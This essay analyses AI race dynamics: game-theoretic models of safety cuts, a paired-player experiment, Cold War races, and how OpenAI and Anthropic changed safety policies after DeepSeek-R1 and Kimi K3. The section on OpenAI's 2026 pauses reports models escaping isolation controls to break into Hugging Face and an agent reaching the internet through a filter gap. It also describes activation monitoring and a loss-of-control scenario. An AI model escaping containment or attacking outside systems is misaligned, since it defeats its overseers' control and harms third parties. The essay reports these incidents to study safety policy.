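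They expect decisiveness to be low when a field is new and nobody knows what will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Actors respond to how decisive they think the race is, so exaggerated claims that progress will be fast and certain can lead them to take needless risks.

### When the laggard gambles

In the model without luck, the laggard never wins and matters only because the leader fears it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) pay more attention to the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, states choose whether to use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it takes the risk. In that case, the danger to both falls when the laggard catches up.

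An invented example shows why. A laggard that plays safe has a 10% chance of winning. If it rushes, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Its rival wins the rest of the time. At e = 0.9, playing safe is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and rushing is worth 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.43, so the laggard rushes. At e = 0.3, playing safe is worth 0.73 and rushing only 0.61. If the hostile laggard (e = 0.9) catches up and has an even chance of winning without taking any risk, playing safe is worth 0.55. Rushing, with the same 30% chance of disaster, is then better only if it wins more than 53% of the time.

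By this reasoning, a Chinese company that has just caught up could be less dangerous than one that is a few months behind and desperate. But the example leaves out the reaction of the leader, who may become more reckless as the laggard becomes more careful.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about close races. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race to build it, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, both tend to race for fear that the other will get there first. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, much as luck does in the model with decisiveness.

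They also let a catastrophe be far worse than losing the race, which is the same as lowering enmity (e) in the 2013 model. If a safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and a catastrophe −4, then a state that would otherwise win safely loses 1 from defeat and 5 from a catastrophe, so e is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. A lead of 0.2 is then enough for full safety. A government can therefore be bitterly hostile to its rival and still have a low e if it takes the danger seriously enough. RAND modelled a similar choice between countries and concluded that their incentives will probably continue to favour speed. The two teams disagree more about how leaders will weigh catastrophe against defeat than about the logic.

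### Seeing a rival stop

A team in the 2013 model makes one choice and cannot change it when its rival does something new. Company leaders say their rivals' behaviour matters a great deal to them. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

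*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether firms in this position could stop without an agreement. In its model, two firms each improve their technology until they decide to stop permanently. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

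If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a ceiling that neither will pass. At the ceiling, the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the extra risk, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. So if one firm stops there, the other will see it and stop too. Because each firm knows this, it can safely stop first.

The ceiling can still be dangerously high. In one of their examples, going further raises a firm's profits at a rate of 80% a year while its rival stands still, and 50 points of this come from taking the rival's business. The rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. The two rates meet after about three and a half years, and by then the chance that a disaster has already happened is 78%. If the firms had no business to take from each other, they would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster. (The model does not specify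 a unit of time, so years are only for illustration.)

When a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, stopping first is riskier. The firm that stops loses business while its rival carries on, and the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so endless racing becomes a possible outcome, though both firms could still stop. In an example with a very high rate of disaster, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years for endless racing to be possible.

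Distrust does more harm. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm might be one that will never stop. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be such a firm, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help. Suppose, with the same values as in the 15-year example, that each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The two can still stop together if the average delay in detection is more than about two years and four months. If the delay is between about seven months and two years and four months, they always race until disaster. News then arrives quickly enough that each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about seven months.

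In this model, the firms learn whether a rival has stopped. A strong release shows that it has not, and a surprising one also shows that it made progress without outsiders noticing. R1 and K3 may therefore have damaged trust even among people who did not change their estimate of the lead. A quiet period does little to restore that trust, because a laboratory that publishes nothing may have given up or may be preparing its next model.

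The ceiling also depends on the assumption that firms that stop cannot start again. If they could, they might stop earlier because each would fear that the other would resume, but they might also go past the ceiling. If existing AI remained dangerous after both had stopped, a higher level of danger could prolong the race, because firms that expected a disaster anyway would have less to lose. Real companies can restart a training run whenever they like, so the argument for the ceiling does not directly apply to them.

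### Capabilities hidden before release

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can speed up or slow down at will. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that AI never gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh were responding to a debate in which Amodei had called for companies to "pace the frontier".

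When firms can see each other's progress, the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. When the risk is low, they race. When it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, they can sustain pacing but not all-out racing. Greater danger makes restraint easier because a disaster would hurt the firms too.

The authors then assume that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A firm could now speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. Invented numbers show how much the delay matters. Say that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 60% a year and its rival's lowers them by 30%. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the firms discount future profits at 50% a year. The formulas then give the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

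| Rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Under 15% a year | None is short enough |
| 17% a year | About 5 months |
| 20% a year | About 13 months |
| 30% a year or more | Any delay |

Companies may race however short the delay is, so a short delay makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. For comparison, OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it, and must have had it in-house for longer. By these numbers, a company that kept a model secret for that long could wreck a pacing arrangement if the rate of disaster were 17%, but not if it were 20%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside the companies and reporting on progress before release.

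In the 2013 model, teams with high capability or enmity should keep their knowledge to themselves, because information about a close rival could only increase the temptation to cut safety when no team could react to another. The advice is almost the opposite when competitors meet repeatedly, since the same information lets them reward restraint and punish secret racing. Openness is therefore more useful for companies that are trying to hold back than for those already in a final sprint.

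### News as evidence and news as a cause

An observer can't expect news to shift her estimate of the risk on average. Some of these results seem to conflict with this principle, called conservation of expected evidence. For example, publishing two teams' capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

An observer who knows that the teams will learn each other's capabilities should already put the risk at 42%. She has a 25% chance of seeing a gap larger than 1, which would lower her estimate to zero, and a 75% chance of seeing a smaller one, which would raise it to 56% on average. Her expected estimate after the news is therefore 0.25 × 0% + 0.75 × 56% = 42%, the same as before it.

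If the teams are going to keep their capabilities private, an observer should put the risk at 33%. If a source told her both capabilities but told the teams nothing, her estimate would fall to 5% for a stronger team with a capability of 1.9 and rise to 95% for one with a capability of 0.1. Her estimate would still average 33%, because the teams would behave as before. If the source told the teams as well, they would change how careful they were, which would raise the average risk to 42%.

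She may also be unsure whether the teams will publish. If she thinks the chances are even, her estimate should be 37.5%. An announcement that they will publish raises it to 42%, and one that they won't lowers it to 33%. Those two figures average 37.5%, so the rule still holds. But the people who decide whether to publish can change the risk itself, and they don't have to wait to learn the decision.

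DeepSeek was in that position with R1. By publishing, it could increase or reduce the danger, depending on how its competitors responded.

### How well the models fit DeepSeek-R1

R1 is most like a leader discovering that its lead is smaller than it thought. Applying the formula for safety requires converting months of lead into units of capability, where one unit is what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save ten months, a seven-month lead is a gap of 0.7, and a fall to four months would raise the risk of disaster from 30% to 60% at e = 1. If it would save only three months, the leader could take full precautions with either lead, and the news would not change the risk. Whether R1 increased the danger therefore depends partly on how much time companies save by cutting safety.

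In the formula, the leader also responds only to the rival that constrains it most. In January 2025 that may well have been an American company, since a Google model shared first place with o1 and R1 on Chatbot Arena. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dropping all precautions saves ten months, Google is two months behind OpenAI, and R1 shows that DeepSeek is five months behind instead of nine. If OpenAI and its rivals all have an enmity of 1, OpenAI's safety is 0.2 both before and after R1, because Google sets the limit. If the enmity between the American companies is only 0.3, and the enmity with DeepSeek is still 1, Google allows a safety of 0.67, while DeepSeek allows 0.9 before R1 and 0.5 after it. DeepSeek then sets the limit instead of Google, and the risk rises from 33% to 50%. So a Chinese release matters most if the rivals care much more about which country wins than about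 which company does.

The assumption of a single prize fits R1 badly. DeepSeek caught up with o1, then fell further behind during 2025 but was still in business, which is hard to describe as one race with one winner. Low decisiveness seems closer to that record and would make R1 less dangerous news. High decisiveness would make more sense if some future system gave its owner a lasting military advantage, which is the kind of race Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind. Amodei's argument that a small difference in chips could decide who is ahead also assumes something like high decisiveness.

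The models also don't account for DeepSeek publishing R1's methods and weights. In all of them, a team can reveal how capable it is without making its rivals more capable. But American companies could use R1's methods, which could have widened the gap again soon after the news had narrowed it. Publishing the weights also made losing less bad, since the losers could use the winner's model, and that amounts to lower enmity in the models.

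Open weights are more worrying in another respect, because anyone who downloads R1 can remove its safeguards. The basic models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but companies that trail the leader also release powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied what happens when the loser's precautions count too. Precautions then slow only the side that takes them but benefit both, so each side takes less care. When nobody knows any capabilities and e = 1, giving the loser's precautions as much weight as the winner's can halve the level of safety.

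Companies had more choices than these models allow. When its rival is closer, a team in the 2013 model can only cut safety, because its capability is fixed. A real company can spend more instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take budgets, decisiveness and what each side knows as given, whereas DeepSeek decided what others would know.

After R1, the rivals also knew different amounts about each other. Anyone could test DeepSeek's model, but OpenAI's unreleased work remained largely hidden, so neither the public case nor the private one applied. DeepSeek might have thought it was nearly level with a leader that knew it was further ahead. The leader would then have little reason to cut safety, while the follower might take risks to win a race it was losing badly.

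Most of these models also reduce capability to a single number. After K3, a company worried about losing customers would have seen a narrow gap, while a defence ministry worried about cyberattacks would have seen a wide one. Using the same formula, they could have chosen very different levels of safety.

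## Whether developers cut safety when a rival catches up

In the formal models, a team's level of safety is a number between 0 and 1. Real companies have no such number, so outsiders have to look for signs that a company's safety margin is shrinking, such as testing its AI models less, weakening its public commitments, releasing earlier than planned or publishing less about its test results.

All of these signs can mislead. A company may release a model early because it finished testing early, or hide its methods to make distillation harder. A weaker commitment changes nothing until the old one would have stopped the company. Even a real cut in safety is evidence of competitive pressure only if it would have been less likely without the rival, and nobody can observe what companies would have done in 2025 without DeepSeek.

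### An experiment with paired players

In a controlled experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company racing a competitor to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half.

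Players also earned more straight away by playing Unsafe. Each earned 1 unit if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After each round, players saw what the other had done and how far each had progressed.

A game lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game:

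risk of setback = maximum risk × Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both the 90% and 60% groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players in a 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

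The prize may help to explain why players behaved the same way with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who plays Unsafe once wins the race by half a step, with a 10% risk of a setback, and earns about 99 units on average. Always playing Unsafe earns only 12. Playing Unsafe once is also the best choice when the maximum is 60%. Players in both groups therefore had a strong reason to stay slightly ahead of their rival.

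Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 players for patterns they had not predicted. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high in the round after a rival played Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 64% of the time.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it depends on the type of regression:

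| Regression | Odds of Unsafe after the rival plays Unsafe | Odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Same effects in every situation | 2.3 times as high | 1.07 times as high (not significant) |
| Effects depend on the last round | 1.8 times as high | 0.74 times as high (p = 0.048) |
| Effects depend on the last round, with a separate baseline for each pair | 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057) | 0.75 times as high (p = 0.064) |

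(A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

The lower two rows describe players who had just played Safe. In the last column, their rivals had just played Safe too. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. The bottom row allows for the possibility that some pairs were more reckless than others from the start, in which case both players' Unsafe moves would tend to occur together even if neither was responding to the other. With this adjustment, the rival's apparent influence shrinks and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

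The experiment therefore moderately supports the idea that people copy a rival's risky behaviour, and gives weaker support to the idea that they take risks because they are behind. It didn't test the effect of a surprise, since players could see their rival's progress throughout. It also had no group without a rival, so it couldn't show how much competition itself mattered.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it hurt nobody else, whereas the disasters in the formal models ruin everyone. The experiment therefore can't show how shared risk would change behavior. People might take more care if their choices could harm others, or less if others bore part of the harm.

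### Sputnik, the missile gap and the bomb

Governments have run races with far more at stake, often while badly misjudging their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues use several of these races to illustrate their model.

Before October 1957, American officials knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. When the Soviets launched Sputnik, he made the delayed American Vanguard project a priority again. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January 1958, so the Soviet lead in launching a satellite was only about four months. Sputnik is a good parallel to R1 because in both cases a public demonstration corrected an underestimate. It shows that such a correction can make a government hurry, but it doesn't show that hurrying caused the failed launch.

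During the missile gap, American officials made the opposite mistake. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which he later admitted was a bluff. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 of these missiles, learned that the Soviets had 4.

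Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the false belief drove the United States into a risky build-up, which reached over 1,000 missiles by 1965. But more than 960 of those missiles came after American officials had learned the truth, so correcting the estimate did not stop the build-up. The government may already have committed itself to many of them, or had other reasons to want them. Similarly, a company that orders data centres because it overestimates a rival will probably still use them after it learns of its mistake. The missile gap is also an example of increased spending, and it doesn't show that anyone dropped safety precautions.

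The atomic bomb project came closer to a direct choice between speed and safety. American leaders did not know how close Germany was to building its own bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations. His colleagues calculated that such a disaster was very unlikely, but he and others stayed worried until after the first test.

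Fear of a German bomb helped start the project, but it can't explain the haste at the end. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test took place in July, when the United States was still at war with Japan. The pressure to move fast can therefore continue after the rival that first caused it is defeated. The physicists did at least examine the danger before going ahead, so they kept some safety margin.

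South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race, because secrecy kept other countries from knowing how far it had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose all these cases to illustrate their model, so we can't tell from them how often misjudging a rival leads to recklessness.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Some AI companies mention their competitors in their safety policies. In April 2025, about twelve weeks after R1, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the rules it uses to test and safeguard dangerous models. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

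The revision added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism and that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

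A rival triggers the clause only if it both catches up and is careless. Similarly, players in the experiment responded more clearly to a rival's Unsafe moves than to its position. A model like R1 would probably not have triggered the clause in 2025, since even critics of its safeguards did not think it could cause severe harm. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions have been met. After a rival publishes a dangerous open-weight model, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little risk.

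Anthropic has gone further in making its commitments depend on competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

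Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which the company will not promise to follow alone. It also contains some commitments for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

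If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors are close but all have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed those safeguards, delaying if it has to. If competitors are close and at least one is careless, Anthropic has no such duty, though it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

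A surprise release could therefore end a written commitment to delay even if the developer's real lead hasn't changed. Suppose Anthropic is 95% sure that no rival is close to a highly capable model, and an unexpectedly strong release lowers its confidence to 70%. Anthropic would no longer have clear evidence of a lead, so its commitment to delay would lapse even if the rival were two years behind.

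Amodei had described the reasoning behind such a policy in an interview with ChinaTalk shortly after R1. He said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months making its systems safe. He thought two years was the largest lead possible. Most estimates for 2026 put the lead between four and eight months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. A quarter of a seven-month lead, the same share as in his example, would allow less than two months of safety work.

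### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A close rival does not always lead developers to cut safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models more than once, even though Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that summer gave it reason to hurry.

On 20 July, four days after K3's release, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, so the company used those failures to write new tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a more serious incident. During internal tests of hacking ability, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests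 but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI set out its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was also cautious because Astra, a forthcoming model, seemed likely to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold.

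OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity it watches. Computing power is scarce in this race, and a company with a fixed supply of chips would have to run its models about a sixth less to monitor everything at that rate.

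On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed this could not happen. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. By November it had brought in outside evaluators, including METR, to work inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

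These pauses are better evidence about safety than any policy document, because they delayed OpenAI. The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which is short compared with a Chinese lag of several months. American competitors are closer, so a month's delay matters more against them.

They are still limited evidence that OpenAI can resist competitive pressure. It acted after its models had got out of control, and a company whose model has broken into another company's systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its rivals are doing. Acting on a danger that has not yet caused an incident would be a harder test. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not previously monitored all of its training runs in which models used tools. The gap might be due to hurry or to a mistaken belief that those runs were safe.

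### Whether competition caused the changes

The best evidence that competition weakened a safety policy comes from Anthropic. In its current policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

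Companies may find it convenient to blame competitors for a decision they wanted to make anyway. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

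A company without rivals could have dealt with both problems by waiting for better tests and better security. Competition meant that a company that waited could fall behind, so it was probably a real cause of the change, though not the only one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly writes that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies what happened but "doesn't seem wrong". He also reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

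The timing suggests Chinese releases were not the main source of this pressure. Anthropic made the change 13 months after R1 and almost five months before K3, when Chinese models had lost ground since early 2025. A month earlier, Amodei had said Anthropic almost never lost business to Chinese competitors. OpenAI and Google were much more likely to take its customers.

Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen". It had so far been able to put in place the safeguards its old policy required. It weakened its commitment because of a race it expected, dropping the promise before it became very hard to keep. A surprise release can add to such expectations, but a company can form them without one.

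OpenAI's clause about careless competitors is easier to connect to R1, because it appeared soon afterwards and fits DeepSeek well. But a change that followed R1 may have had other causes. Anthropic had been loosening its detailed rules before R1 appeared. In October 2024 it changed the interval between its full assessments from three months to six months of accumulated improvements to a model, saying that the shorter interval had forced its staff to test often instead of thoroughly. In March 2025, ten weeks after R1, it dropped a promise to design tests for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below. That revision may have continued the earlier trend rather than been a response to DeepSeek.

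The interval between assessments also shows why testing times are hard to interpret. Halving the number of tests could reduce the safety margin, or increase it if each test became more than twice as good at finding dangers. There is also little evidence about whether developers cut tests to release models earlier. After R1, Altman promised to bring some releases forward, but he didn't mention cutting tests to do so.

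Some safety measures became stronger after R1. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. But that month it also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand, arguing that stolen models were not the main danger at that level. In 2026 it began publishing risk reports every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases.

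Companies are also publishing more about their safety practices, partly because the law requires it. OpenAI released a governance framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets new rules in California and the European Union. Such laws also apply to competitors, so a company gains less by being careless. Amodei made this point to ChinaTalk, saying that a single law can bind all the American companies but nothing comparable binds both the United States and China.

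OpenAI has paused despite competitive pressure, and it now wants developers to agree on shared limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an article published by ai-today.org in December 2026, reports that the company said its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

### Safeguards on Chinese models

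American companies' fears about careless competitors depend partly on how careful Chinese companies are. Soon after R1's release, Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's models would provide information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said they did worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against providing it. He didn't think the models were dangerous yet, but warned that later ones might be within a year or so.

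Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei gave no figures that others could check. But the British and American testers later found something similar in K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It is less clear whether DeepSeek itself has improved, because CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 measured the model's abilities and not its safeguards.

A company may have weak safeguards for reasons other than a rush to catch up. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after downloading it, so a company that publishes its weights gains less from adding them. Some Chinese companies have also made formal safety commitments. Zhipu AI, like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds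 they had set. Such promises are weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure, as Anthropic's change of policy shows.

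## How a smaller lead bears on the probability of catastrophe

A smaller lead may put developers under pressure, but that alone doesn't show that a catastrophe becomes more likely, and people who have studied the question disagree about whether the risk rises or falls. Those who see the American lead as time for safety work, or as protection against an authoritarian power, think a smaller lead is more dangerous. Others think that two equal powers have better reasons to cooperate. Published weights also raise the question of whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

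These arguments also concern different disasters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country that races may be overtaken anyway, provoke a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. A lead that protects a country from being overtaken may not help it control its AI.

### A lead as time for safety

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, made the first argument familiar. An American company slightly ahead of a Chinese one finds signs that its most advanced AI has goals of its own. In one ending the company keeps racing and humanity loses control. In the other it slows down and uses its lead to build a system it can trust. The argument needs three premises:

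1. Safety research makes advanced AI less dangerous, but it takes time.
2. A developer can afford to delay until a rival is about to overtake it.
3. A developer that can afford to delay will do so.

If all three are true, every month lost from the lead is a month lost for safety. The argument is about loss of control.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a model that shows how much the first premise could matter. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At any moment in that period:

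danger per month = (danger from the current model + danger from training a stronger one) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows by about 0.086 a month. A year of research therefore reduces all later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and uses them as illustrations, not estimates.

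Suppose a developer pauses at the start of the period, so that its AI stops improving while safety research continues. Gan's formula then gives these risks:

| Length of pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% |
| 2 months | 69% |
| 4 months | 63% |
| 8 months | 51% |
| 12 months | 40% |

If the leader would use its whole lead to pause, a fall in the lead from eight months to four (the range of most estimates for 2026) raises the risk of catastrophe from 51% to 63%. If it would use only a quarter of its lead, as in Amodei's example, the pause shrinks from two months to one and the risk rises from 69% to 72%. If it would not pause at all, the risk is 75% with either lead.

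So the argument depends heavily on the third premise, and Gan's model gives reasons to doubt it. In the model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. Each company keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the three companies would require if they acted together. If one company alone slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that they devote to more capable AI from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three adopted that pace, the risk would fall to 6%.

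Real companies have recently shown more restraint than this. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Altman also scaled back development at OpenAI, writing that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports both decisions, along with Amodei's warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. But OpenAI's pauses that summer followed incidents in which its models had escaped their controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before those incidents began. A company that slows down after an accident gives up some of its lead, but later than the argument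 requires.

The government has not required companies to use more of their lead for safety work. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

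Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. In his model, if every company raised the share of its computing power given to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because the companies would respond by racing faster. If they were also bound to a common pace, the risk would be 4%.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a country can use its lead to slow down in a way that no single company can. A company eight months ahead of China but only two months ahead of an American competitor cannot safely pause for eight months. A rule that bound every American company would remove that obstacle. In Gan's model, the best common pace that delays the end of the period by no more than 12 months lowers the risk from 75% to 47%. If this reply is right, a strong Chinese release matters most when American companies are ready to slow down together, because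 only then does the lead over China limit how long they can do so.

The first premise is also open to doubt. In Gan's model, if people learned nothing from safety research, a delay would only expose them to dangerous AI for longer, and companies would not slow down even if they acted together. The table also assumes that computing capacity stays constant during the pause, but a company that paused would probably keep installing chips and could move faster when it resumed. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common pace can reduce it by at most 21 percentage points instead of 69.

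### A lead as protection against a hostile power

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei treats the lead as a question of power between states. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, he wrote, the United States and China would both have such AI, in what he called a "bipolar" world. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and the world would be "unipolar."

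Amodei then argues that a bipolar world might not stay balanced, because China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI and has a large industrial base to build weapons. He adds that a lead might last, because AI can help to build better AI. Finally, he argues that the Chinese government, which he describes as authoritarian, aggressive abroad and responsible for human rights violations, would do more harm with a dominant position than democracies would. He concludes that the United States should protect its lead by keeping chips from China.

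This argument is mainly about war and military domination. Amodei writes that the aim is not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. The argument does not apply to loss of control, since an AI that escapes its makers is no safer if they are American. Lasting domination without a war would count as a catastrophe only if one regards it as a government's misuse of AI.

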